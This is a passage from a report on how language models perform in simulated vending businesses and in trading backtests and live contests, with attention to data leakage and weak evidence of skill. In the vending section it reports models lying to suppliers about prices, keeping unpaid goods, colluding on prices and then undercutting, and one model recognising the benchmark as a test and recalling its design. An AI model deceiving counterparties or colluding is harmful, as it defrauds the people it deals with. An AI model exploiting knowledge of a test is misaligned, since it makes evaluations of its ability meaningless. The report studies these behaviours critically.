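| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The solo averages come from five or six runs each and the Arena averages from four games, so small differences could be due to chance. The three models tested both ways made 22% less in the Arena on average, probably because they were competing. GPT-6 Sol, the best model, led Grok 4.7 by $3,891 when they worked alone but by only $2,600 when they competed.

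Comparisons with people are much weaker. In the original test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, one person played once and finished with about $844, a very low bar for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged about $2,218. Epoch AI's page on *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

GPT-6 Astra makes about a quarter of that $63,000. The highest scores have been rising by $822 a month, and at that pace they would take nearly five more years to reach it. But the $63,000 is an estimate of what is possible. Andon Labs did not have someone run the machine for a year to measure it, and an excellent shopkeeper might make much less.

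### From breakdowns to broken promises

Early models often failed by losing track of events. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as though its deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, and could not restock the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it sent an email headed "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination".

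The best models now work steadily through the year, and Andon Labs finds that they also get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Some of them lie when they negotiate. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and kept goods it had not paid for.

These tactics make the scores harder to interpret, because part of a model's profit may come from behaviour that would fail outside the simulation. A real supplier might check the claim or refuse to deal with the buyer again, and a real company could face legal action. But dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs says GPT-6 Astra, which made the most money, never lied.

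Inc. Russia describes a price war in the Arena in July. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once its rivals had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it cut its price to $2.14 the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management about its rival's behaviour.

Sellers who agree on a price can each gain briefly by undercutting the others. Suppose three machines agree to charge $2.15, and together they sell 90 bottles a day to customers who always choose the cheapest. Each machine sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If one drops its price by a cent, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, but once the others follow, each makes only $19.20. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements over its games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5.5 considered colluding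 about thirty times in September and rejected it every time.

*AutoVend* (2026) lists tests in which models run simulated businesses other than vending machines, including online shops, a supermarket and several stores sharing a warehouse. It also notes that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A model might make money because it forecasts demand well, or because it found one generous supplier in the first week.

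### Practice, luck and the one run of history

Libratus and Pluribus, like AlphaGo Zero, could practise against copies of themselves under fixed rules. A trader has only one history of market prices to learn from. Each crisis in it happened once, and the investors involved may have changed their methods since. Laboratory asset markets can repeat the same conditions, but only with an invented asset and a small group of traders.

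Researchers can also remove much of the luck from poker results. The GTO Wizard test uses AIVAT, a method that estimates how much the cards and the players' random choices helped each side, then subtracts that from the result. This cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so 5,000 hands give about as much information as 50,000 would without it. The method requires knowing the odds of every card and the strategy of at least one player. Nobody knows the odds of a bank failure or an interest-rate cut that precisely, so traders cannot use this method to get evidence of skill sooner.

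Safe play is also worth less in a market than in poker. A balanced poker strategy makes money whenever the opponent makes a costly mistake, even if the player doesn't notice. The nearest equivalent for an investor is an index fund, which gives other traders little to exploit but earns only about the market return. To beat the best traders, a language model has to find their mistakes and bet on them, and it can make mistakes of its own in doing so.

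Traders, however, don't have to trade constantly. A poker player who folds every hand still loses money to the forced bets, while an investor who sees no good opportunity can keep her money in Treasury bills. A model that would lose to professionals if it had to trade all day might still make money by trading only on the few occasions when it has information they lack.

Simulated businesses are less repetitive than poker, but their designers still decide what can happen, and a model may have been trained on descriptions of those decisions. In November 2026 the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. This is a form of look-ahead leakage, since a real shopkeeper has to discover how well products sell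 and how buyers respond to price.

This knowledge didn't help Fable 5.2 much. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and its trading partners as possibly fake. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th. The simulation can't show whether it would have done better in a real shop, where bankruptcies and complaints are ordinary events, or been just as cautious with real money.

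Content distribution falls between poker and trading. A video service gets much faster feedback than a long-term investor, but video creators behave like poker opponents. If the service rewards long viewing times, creators can pad their videos to rank higher, and the service will have to change its ranking. Old viewing records won't show what creators will try next, because those records contain only videos made for the old ranking.

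## Trading on past data, and how leaked knowledge inflates the results

Designers of a simulated vending machine have to invent its customers, but a trading simulation can use real prices. In a backtest, researchers replay a past period and let a model trade in it as if it were the present. Backtests cost little money to run, and researchers can repeat them with every new model. But the outcomes are already on record, so they can easily leak to the model.

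### How a backtest works

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, describes a backtest with 56 large American companies ("beta" is a portfolio's exposure to movements of the whole market). It works like this:

1. The harness stops the clock at the close of a trading day and collects what was public at that moment, including prices, recent returns and news headlines.
2. The model receives this information along with its cash and holdings, and replies with a list of orders.
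3. The harness fills the orders at the next day's opening prices and deducts trading costs.
4. The clock moves forward five trading days and the cycle repeats until the period ends.

Wang then subtracts the part of the return that came from the market and from known investing styles, such as buying recent winners, to get alpha.

A mistake at almost any step can inflate the return. In the first step, the harness may show the model news that was not yet public. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date alone. If a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes, such a test lets the strategy buy at the 16:00 price.

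Wang measured this error with a simple trading rule that uses no language model. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reporting better-than-expected results or a raised outlook, and bets against the share after a headline reporting the opposite. On data from 2026, the rule gained 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines by date. When he matched them by publication time and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.067% per trade.

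Even when the data in a backtest is correctly timestamped, the model may have learned what happened next during its training. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, no data and asked how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. A model that remembers this much could show large profits in a backtest of 2022 even if it couldn't make money in later trading.

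### Missing failures, famous shares and free trades

Survivorship bias arises when a test leaves out companies that failed. Suppose an index contained ten companies a decade ago, and since then nine have doubled in value and one has gone bankrupt. An investor who put the same amount into all ten would have gained 80%, but a backtest on the nine survivors shows a gain of 100%.

The bias can be large even when no company goes bankrupt. Wang's 56 companies are large today partly because their shares did well. Equal investments in all 56 would have gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, so a model that picked from this list at random would probably have looked skilled.

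Researchers also often test on very few shares. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier tests of trading agents, including one on three shares over three months and another on five shares over six months. The choice of shares can decide whether a model appears to make money. In *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, traded different numbers of Dow Jones shares over the same four months. It lost 4.6% with five shares, gained 3.2% with ten and lost 0.5% with thirty.

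Finally, a backtest may leave out trading costs. If a strategy replaces its whole portfolio every day at a cost of 0.1%, the costs add up to about 25% of its capital over a year of 250 trading days. Leaving out costs therefore inflates results most for the most active strategies.

### Profit Mirage

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much of trading agents' profit disappears when the model cannot have read about the period being traded. They ran five published agents on GPT-4o, a 2024 model whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in the second and third quarters of 2021, before that cutoff, and in the second half of 2024, after it. The researchers chose these periods because the market rose by almost the same amount in both, 13.8% and 13.4%.

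Every agent did much worse in the later period, with total returns falling by 50% to 72% and Sharpe ratios by 51% to 62%. At that rate, an agent that gained 40% in 2021 would have gained only 11% to 20% in 2024.

Li, Zeng and colleagues overstate the fall when they call the later returns a "statistical zero", because a positive return that falls by 72% is still positive. The test also compares only two periods. Markets with the same overall return can differ in many other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole fall.

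Two further tests support the explanation, one much more strongly than the other. In one, the researchers asked three models 2,000 questions about market history from January 2022 to June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how shares had reacted to major events. The models could clearly recall enough market history to trade on it instead of making predictions.

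In the weaker test, the researchers altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing real prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. The agents may have relied on memory, but an agent that always recommends buying would also give the same answers.

*Profit Mirage* also contains a result that doesn't fit its thesis. The researchers tested nine existing systems on five shares and Bitcoin between July 2024 and June 2025, again after GPT-4o's training data ended. HedgeAgents, which several of the same researchers had built, beat buying and holding on all six assets. Their new system, FactFin, did better still, gaining 165% on Tesla against 58% for holding the share.

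Memory of the period can't explain these gains. The agents may have had real skill, but the test covered only one year and six well-known assets, including Tesla, Nvidia and Bitcoin. FactFin is still interesting because its language model writes the code for a trading strategy instead of choosing individual trades. This leaves fewer opportunities for memorized information about a particular week to affect the results.

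### Twenty years of American shares

Li, Kim and colleagues dealt with the narrow choice of shares and the omission of failed companies in earlier tests. They first repeated a test of FinMem, an agent with a layered memory of past events, over six months in 2022 and 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla. In the repeat, it gained 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with the larger GPT-4o. Both versions still did better than holding Tesla, which would have lost 20%, but on Microsoft they did worse than holding the share.

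The main test ran from 2004 to 2024. The researchers drew shares from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window, including companies that later left the stock exchange. They compared FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, with holding the shares and with specialised algorithms such as ARIMA, a standard statistical method for forecasting a series from its past values. The table gives the results for shares chosen at random and for shares that had recently risen.

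| Strategy | Random shares: annual return | Random shares: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: annual return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinAgent had the highest return on recent winners, but its Sharpe ratio was about a quarter of the ratio for holding the shares. Its volatility was lower (30.6% against 37.4%), so extra risk doesn't explain the gap. The researchers averaged each measure over many separate tests, so a few very large gains may have raised the average return without raising the average ratio much. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha. FinAgent's alpha on recent winners was 6.6%, which would be excellent if real but could easily be luck (p = 0.35).

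The agents lost to simple strategies even though leakage should have helped them, since the models' training data probably covered most of these years. One possible reason is that a model retains far more about Tesla than about a mid-sized insurer that left the index in 2009, so leakage helps less in a test that covers many companies.

The agents also misjudged how much risk to take. In years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, they were too cautious to benefit from the rise. FinAgent had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.12 and FinMem −0.19, compared with 0.61 for holding the shares. In years when the index lost at least 20%, the agents were too aggressive, with ratios of −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem, compared with −0.28 for holding. The evidence on falling markets is limited because 2008 was the only calendar year of the period in which the index fell that far, though 2022 came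 close.

Li, Kim and colleagues conclude that larger models don't reliably trade better. In the six-month test on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft shares, GPT-4o-mini earned more than GPT-4o in six of eight comparisons. The test is a weak basis for a forecast about future models because it compares two versions of one 2024 model on only four shares, over a period when a few large price movements could have decided the ranking.

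### Beating an index without choosing good shares

Researchers can also reduce leakage by hiding which companies and dates the data describe. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Knowing to Doing* with the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. In an early check, a model given only prices and a company's real stock code recommended buying the share as a "defensive blue-chip", which it could not have inferred from the prices. When the researchers replaced the codes with aliases but kept the prices the same, the model declined to trade in all 25 cases.

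The disguise seems to have worked. When ten models tried to identify the hidden shares, even the best model included the right share in its five guesses only 10% of the time.

Ten leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 then traded the disguised shares over the period from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026. In their median runs, five beat the index, which gained 36.9%. Qwen3.6-Plus gained the most, at 85.3%.

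Zhu and colleagues then divided each return into three parts. The first is the return common to all the shares. The second comes from style, meaning characteristics found in many shares, such as high volatility or a strong recent rise. The third, selection alpha, is what the model gained or lost by choosing particular shares with those characteristics. The table gives each model's average over its runs, which can differ a good deal from the median.

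| Model | Common return | Style | Selection alpha | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% | +70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% | +51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% | +36.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% | −23.7% |

Qwen3.6-Plus beat the index by 33 percentage points on average because it held the kinds of shares that were rising. Its choice of individual shares slightly reduced its return, and someone who picked at random among shares with the same characteristics would have done about as well. The return from choosing individual shares, called selection alpha, was negative for nine of the ten models and roughly zero for Claude Opus 4.7.

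All ten models gained from style, and as a group they favoured volatile shares that had recently moved a lot. This looks more like a habit that happened to suit the period than ten separate predictions. Choosing the right style could still be a skill, and this method would count the profit as style even if a model bought volatile shares because it foresaw that they would rise. A test in a market where such shares fell would help to distinguish skill from habit.

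The four models with the worst selection alpha also traded the most. Their annual turnover was 73 to 101 times the portfolio, compared with 14 to 44 times for the others. In this simulation, buying cost 0.05% and selling 0.15%, so replacing the portfolio 50 times a year would cost about 10%.

Specialised algorithms did well on the same shares. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 of them on data up to 2022. A neural network called SFM gained 86.6%, about the same as Qwen3.6-Plus's median run, but its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, against 24.5% for Qwen. SFM was the best of the eight algorithms in the main results, so luck may have helped it. The contest also suited numerical models, because it provided only prices and figures calculated from them. It included no news or company accounts, so language models couldn't use their main advantage, the ability to read.

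### Trading after the training cutoff

STOCKBENCH gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, news and company figures and had them trade shares in 20 Dow Jones companies. The trading period, 3 March to 30 June 2025, came after the models' training data ended, to avoid leakage. The researchers ran each model three times and averaged the results.

Eight of the 13 models earned more than a passive portfolio holding equal amounts of the 20 shares, which returned 0.4%. The best model returned 2.5%, and all 13 had a smaller maximum loss than the passive portfolio. These results are more favorable than the abstract suggests; according to the abstract, most models struggled to beat buying and holding.

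These leads are too small to establish skill. The simulation charged no trading costs, although the models could trade every day. It lasted only 82 trading days, over which even a trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 would have an expected t-statistic of only about 1.1. In a separate comparison, every model did worse than the passive portfolio from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and better from May to August, when it rose. Li, Kim and colleagues found that their agents lagged in rising markets, so neither pattern seems to be a fixed trait of language models.

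Wang's backtest covers more varied conditions, including the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and most of 2026. Six models made 91 runs, and none had a significant alpha. In the median run, the market and investing styles accounted for 78% of the return. To test individual decisions, Wang compared each one with the same decision about a random share from the same industry. The models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where the 50th would mean no skill.

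The models used the news, but it didn't help them. The five that traded regularly all favoured shares with good news, yet the news scores had almost no relation to returns over the following week (a rank correlation of 0.004). Two of the models earned as much when Wang removed the headlines. The models were better at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, it reduced its shareholdings by 30 percentage points on average. Following instructions is useful to a person who already has a good strategy, but it isn't evidence that the model could find one.

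Wang tested small and mid-sized models, not the strongest ones of 2026, and each run lasted a year or less. As with STOCKBENCH, a moderately skilled trader could easily fail to get a statistically significant result in that time. Luck also made a large difference. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

In a second paper, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) looked at moments when a good reader of news might have the best chance. Models from four companies decided whether to trade before 598 earnings announcements, and whether to buy after 409 cases in which bad news had pushed a share down by at least 3% in a day. None of them beat simply buying every time. An agent built on Gemini was barely selective, buying after 96% of the falls.

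Wang also gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's stock code and the dates, and asked which way the shares would move after the results. It was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% for those after it. Fewer announcements came after the cutoff, so part of this gap could be luck. In the trading test, the Gemini agent gained 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff when it could see company names, and lost 0.26% after it.

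### Predicting the reaction to headlines

The best evidence that language models can predict returns comes from *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023, last revised 2025). Lopez-Lira and Tang asked GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 American companies were good, bad or neutral for the companies' share prices. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended.

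A portfolio based on GPT-4's answers moved the right way in the market's first reaction on about 90% of days. This shows that the model understands what news means for investors, but nobody could trade on that first reaction, because prices moved before an order could reach the market.

Prices kept drifting in the same direction for another day or two. A strategy that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. Its Sharpe ratio over the whole period was 2.97, far better than most funds achieve.

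Trading costs would take much of this gain. Suppose the strategy replaces all its holdings every day. It makes four trades, buying and later selling the shares it expects to rise, and selling and later buying back the ones it expects to fall. If each trade costs 0.05%, the four cost 0.20% a day and leave a gain of 0.14%. The strategy loses money if each trade costs more than 0.085%. The drift was strongest in small companies, whose shares usually cost more to trade. Lopez-Lira and Tang accept that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the drift.

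Larger models did better here. GPT-3.5 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.66, while most of the basic models had negative Sharpe ratios. This comparison is more relevant to the forecast than the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because it covers 12 models and thousands of companies.

GPT-4's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. The last figure corresponds to a t-statistic of about 0.8, so the strategy's profit was no longer distinguishable from luck.

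Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices absorbed news faster as more investors used language models. This may explain the later decline, but it can't explain most of the fall between 2021 and 2022, because ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so nobody could have used it to earn the best returns in this backtest. A fair test of a past year would use only the models that existed then.

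Wang's 2026 results are consistent with this decline. An hour after a headline appeared, he found no measurable price movement left to profit from. But he studied large companies, where Lopez-Lira and Tang had found less drift, so some drift may remain in smaller ones.

Language models seem to be worse at interpreting past prices than at interpreting headlines. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that models overestimate how much recent returns will continue, as human investors often do. The models in Zhu and colleagues' test may have made the same mistake when they favoured shares that had just moved sharply.

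One answer is to combine a language model with numerical models. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) describes such a system, which trades anonymised shares and uses a neural network to rank them. It had a higher Sharpe ratio than an S&P 500 fund in all 20 runs, by 0.76 on average. The runs differed only in their random starting points, so this is much weaker evidence than success in 20 different periods. Two variants of the system beat the fund in only 12 and 10 of their 20 runs. Because the system contains several trained models, its results don't show how much the language model contributed.

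## Trading in live markets

A live test avoids look-ahead leakage because tomorrow's prices don't exist yet. Some live tests use real money, and others use paper accounts, which record what an order would have earned at current prices without sending it to an exchange. Paper accounts therefore don't show whether anyone would have taken the other side of the trade. With either kind of test, as Wang points out, a model released next year can never trade on the days when this year's models competed.

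### One trade from start to finish

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two groups of agents that their own laboratory, DX Research Group, runs for its users. One group traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire, on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid from June to August 2026. Most of these agents ran on the Chinese model Qwen3.7-Plus and had accounts with $10,000 of simulated money.

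The harness starts a cycle at intervals of 15 minutes to four hours. It shows the agent its holdings, its user's strategy and the state of the market, including the three assets with the largest gains, the three with the largest losses and the three with the most trading. The design of this display partly determined which assets the agents traded. About 100 assets were available, but 47% of new positions were in assets from those three groups, compared with 9% if the agents had chosen at random. They picked the third-largest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was similar but not shown in the groups.

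The model then judges which asset to trade and in which direction. These agents tended to trade in the direction prices were already moving. On average, prices had risen 1.4% in the four hours before such a purchase and fell 0.07% in the next four, which is indistinguishable from no change.

An agent that puts up $1,000 with leverage of five, the median in this group, controls a $5,000 position. A price fall of about 20% would wipe out the $1,000, and the exchange forcibly closes the position (a liquidation) shortly before that. A careful trader would use less leverage on a volatile asset, but the agents' median leverage was five for both the calmest sixth of their positions and the most volatile sixth, where prices were almost six times as volatile. A typical hourly price move changed the value of the trader's stake by 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.8% in the most volatile. Cutting leverage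 to 0.9 in the most volatile group would have made the two equally risky.

Liquidations ended only 3% of positions but caused 74% of gross losses. Telling the agents to calculate how far the price could move before a liquidation didn't help. They made the calculation before 45% of entries but still chose the same position sizes, and those trades were liquidated more often than the others (5.8% against 1.2%). A harness could instead reject orders with too much leverage.

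The agent then sends its order, ideally with a second order that closes the position automatically if the loss reaches a set limit. Over one two-day period, a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions without this second order.

At the platform's latest fee, a $5,000 position costs $2.75 to open and $2.75 to close. An agent that opened and closed ten of these a day would pay $55, or 0.55% of a $10,000 account. Fees made the group's losses worse but weren't the main cause. The agents had lost $217,000 by late July at that fee, and would have lost $148,000 without fees.

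In later cycles, the agent reviews the position and decides whether to close it. About 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in their first 24 hours, but half of those ended in a loss. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing every position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points. They tested 16 such exit rules, and none would have made the group profitable.

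The agents in Wang's backtest also timed the market badly, selling during the crash of 2020 and buying back late. They held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Across the test's three periods, the shares they sold beat the S&P 500 by an average of 0.32% over the five days after each sale.

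The notes an agent writes for its next cycle can mislead it. One of Barton and colleagues' agents opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and still cited it three weeks later. Agents that wrote to memory more often earned less, though losing agents may just have had more to write about.

### A 41% win rate

Barton and colleagues also compared these agents with 1,961 human traders on Hyperliquid who had between $1,000 and $100,000 in their accounts. Over four days in August 2026, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for the human traders. Both groups typically held a position for about two hours.

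A win rate alone doesn't show who made money, because it ignores the size of the gains and losses. A trader breaks even when her win rate equals

average loss ÷ (average gain + average loss)

A trader who gains an average of $30 on winning trades and loses an average of $10 on losing ones needs to win 25% of the time to break even. If those amounts are reversed, she needs to win 75% of the time. A trader who wins 41% of the time can make money if her average gain is more than 1.44 times her average loss.

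*Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* (ShiZhen AI, 2025) reports that partway through the first Alpha Arena, a live trading contest between language models, Qwen3-Max had made money on only 32% of its 22 trades, but its account was up 32%.

However, the Hyperliquid agents also did badly on other measures. Their median trade lost 0.09%, while the median human trade roughly broke even. Over a week, 15% of the agents' accounts made money, compared with 53% of the human accounts.

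The evidence that the agents did worse than people is weaker than the evidence that they lost money. The comparison covers only 353 trades by agents, which aren't independent because they all fell within the same four days. The agents bet on rising prices 78% of the time and the people 60%, so part of the gap may be due to which way the market moved that week. The human traders came from a leaderboard sample, so they may have been better than average. However, the agents' paper accounts filled every order at the current price, which made their results look better.

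The laboratory's other group used real money. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents running on Qwen3-235B traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes or internet trends. The median account kept 49% of its value, and 16% made a profit. Each exchange of one coin for another cost 2.3%, so moving a whole account into a coin and back 15 times would have halved it even if prices had never changed. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do in a market with lower trading costs.

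### Alpha Arena's cryptocurrency contest

In the first Alpha Arena, held in October and November 2025, the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures on Hyperliquid for just over two weeks. According to the company's post, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, all six had the same prompt and harness and received only numerical market data. As in the backtest on disguised Chinese shares, they could not use the news.

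The table gives the final returns from *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain*.

| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

Together the models lost about 28% of their money. Some details are uncertain. For example, the final balance ForkLog reports for Claude implies a loss of 42%.

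The models behaved differently under the same instructions. Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often bet on falling prices, while Claude rarely did, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Nof1 found that GPT-5 and Gemini kept reversing their positions, while Qwen took large positions but closed losing ones quickly. Small changes to the prompt also altered the models' behaviour, so slightly different wording might have changed the ranking.

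The winner's lead also depended on when the contest ended. DeepSeek was up 22% on 23 October, but only 5% when the contest closed 11 days later.

### Four contests in American technology shares

In late 2025 Nof1 gave eight models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.20, $10,000 for each of four two-week contests trading US technology shares. It gave the models a variety of trading signals in one contest, told them to trade defensively in another, and showed them how their rivals were doing in a third. The last involved high leverage.

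The models together lost about a third of their capital, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor and Business Standard carried in 2026. ForkLog reports that Grok 4.20 gained 12% overall and made money in all four contests. If so, the other seven models were profitable in two of their 28 results. Profiting in four contests is more impressive than profiting in one, but all four covered the same kind of shares, so a few good bets could have paid off in each.

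Grok 4.20 did best in the contest where it could see its rivals' performance. It made 158 trades there, about 16 per trading day, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, says that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini readily bet on falling ones, and Qwen readily used high leverage. A firm that replaced one model with another in the same harness could therefore end up with a very different portfolio.

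Azhang explains the losses by saying that language models "can't really make money by themselves". He thinks they are good at research and at choosing tools, but bad at weighing the many things that move a share price, such as analysts' ratings or sales by company insiders. As a result, they mistime trades, get trade sizes wrong and trade too often. He says they need a sophisticated harness and data platform to have any chance. Nof1 benefits from this view because it is building a system that lets private investors create trading agents, but the same failures appear in the Hyperliquid records.

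Other public contests have had similar results. Flat Circle, a blog about AI, tracked 11 of them. At least one model made money in every contest, as we would expect from chance alone, but the median model made money in only two.

### Four tests by researchers

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, which ran five models in each of four harnesses. Each combination decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold each of two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), models used current prices and news to divide a portfolio among several assets. In *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models received only prices, their holdings and a set of tools, and had to find any news themselves.

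The fourth test was in foreign exchange. According to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models each started with $100,000 and could trade major currencies, precious metals and the S&P index. They had the same tools and live data, and chose their own strategies.

| Test | Period | Entrants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Market Arena | August–September 2025 | 5 models in 4 harnesses | None of the 20 combinations earned more than holding Tesla |
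| LiveTradeBench | August–October 2025 | 21 models | All gained on US shares; 17 lost on Polymarket |
| AI-Trader | October–November 2025 | 6 models | Three beat the index in the US, none in Shanghai and one in cryptocurrency |
| HKU test | Six weeks from April 2026 | 10 models | Returns from +9.9% to −15.1% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that agents "consistently outperform" buying and holding, but their results contradict this. Tesla rose 46.9% during the test, while the best combination gained 40.8%. Only two of the 20 combinations beat holding Bitcoin, whose price barely moved. Most beat holding the drug company BioMarin, whose shares fell 6.9%, but an agent that spends much of its time out of the market will usually do worse than a rising share and better than a falling one, even if it has no skill.

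In *LiveTradeBench*, every model made money on shares, gaining 1.8% to 6.3%, but Yu and colleagues' table of returns doesn't include a market index for comparison. On Polymarket, the median model lost 22% in 50 trading days. *LiveTradeBench* also doesn't model how orders are filled, which matters more for small prediction markets than for shares such as Apple.

### Does the model or the harness matter more?

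Qian and colleagues found that the harness matters more than the model. GPT-4.1 gained 40.8% trading Tesla stock in one harness and lost 38.7% in another. But the model also mattered a great deal. In the harness where GPT-4.1 lost 38.7%, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 21.9%.

Another harness had the same return, to two decimal places, with all five models on each of the four assets. This probably means that the language model had no effect on that harness's trades, though Qian and colleagues treat it as a sign of robustness. If so, the result would make models look less important than they are.

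Barton and colleagues tested more directly whether the choice of model matters by giving Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models the same 416 situations from their platform. The three models' decisions were indistinguishable in quality. When asked again, Claude changed its choice in 35% of cases, and the Qwen models did so in at least 90%. Claude cost $204 to run, while Qwen3.7-Plus cost $8. If these results hold elsewhere, most traders would gain more by improving the harness than by paying for a stronger model. But all three models worked with the same data and tools, which may have left a stronger model little room to do better.

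AI-Trader and the HKU test each used one harness for every model, and the returns still differed widely. Some of that variation is luck. Barton and colleagues found that an agent could lose $88 or gain $21 depending on whether it ran 15 minutes earlier or later.

### Risk control and overtrading

Fan and colleagues argue that models succeed in different markets by controlling risk. Their best example is MiniMax-M2, a Chinese model that gained 9.6% in the US, where the Nasdaq-100 fund gained 1.9%. It also came closest to the index in Shanghai, and in both markets its largest fall was smaller than any other model's. But in cryptocurrency it lost 14.8%, slightly more than the index. DeepSeek V3.1 did best there because it held up to 41% of its portfolio in cash while prices fell.

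DeepSeek's judgement was uneven. On 10 October 2025, it searched for news and found that Donald Trump had threatened large tariffs on Chinese goods. It cut technology shares from about 99% of its portfolio to 70% and moved into cash, food and electricity companies, which reduced its losses when the Nasdaq fell by more than 3% that day. Later that month, it searched for news again, but bought Chinese bank and energy shares based on a single report it hadn't checked, and missed a rise in the wider market.

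The HKU test also suggests that more trading and more risk don't bring higher returns. DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, and DeepSeek and Claude had substantial losses. The three most profitable models, Qwen3.5 Plus, Kimi K2.5 and Seed-2.0-Lite, made between 500 and 800. (The press release names Qwen as the winner but says elsewhere that Kimi had the highest return. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, list Qwen first.)

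Trading less isn't enough to make money. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max made the fewest trades in AI-Trader's US test, and both did worse than the index. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small in the HKU test and roughly broke even.

### Why general ability doesn't predict returns

Both HKU Business School and Fan and colleagues report that models with strong general reasoning were not necessarily good traders. Yu and colleagues compared models' trading returns with their scores on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.05 with returns on shares and −0.38 with returns on Polymarket. With only 21 models, even the second figure could easily be due to chance.

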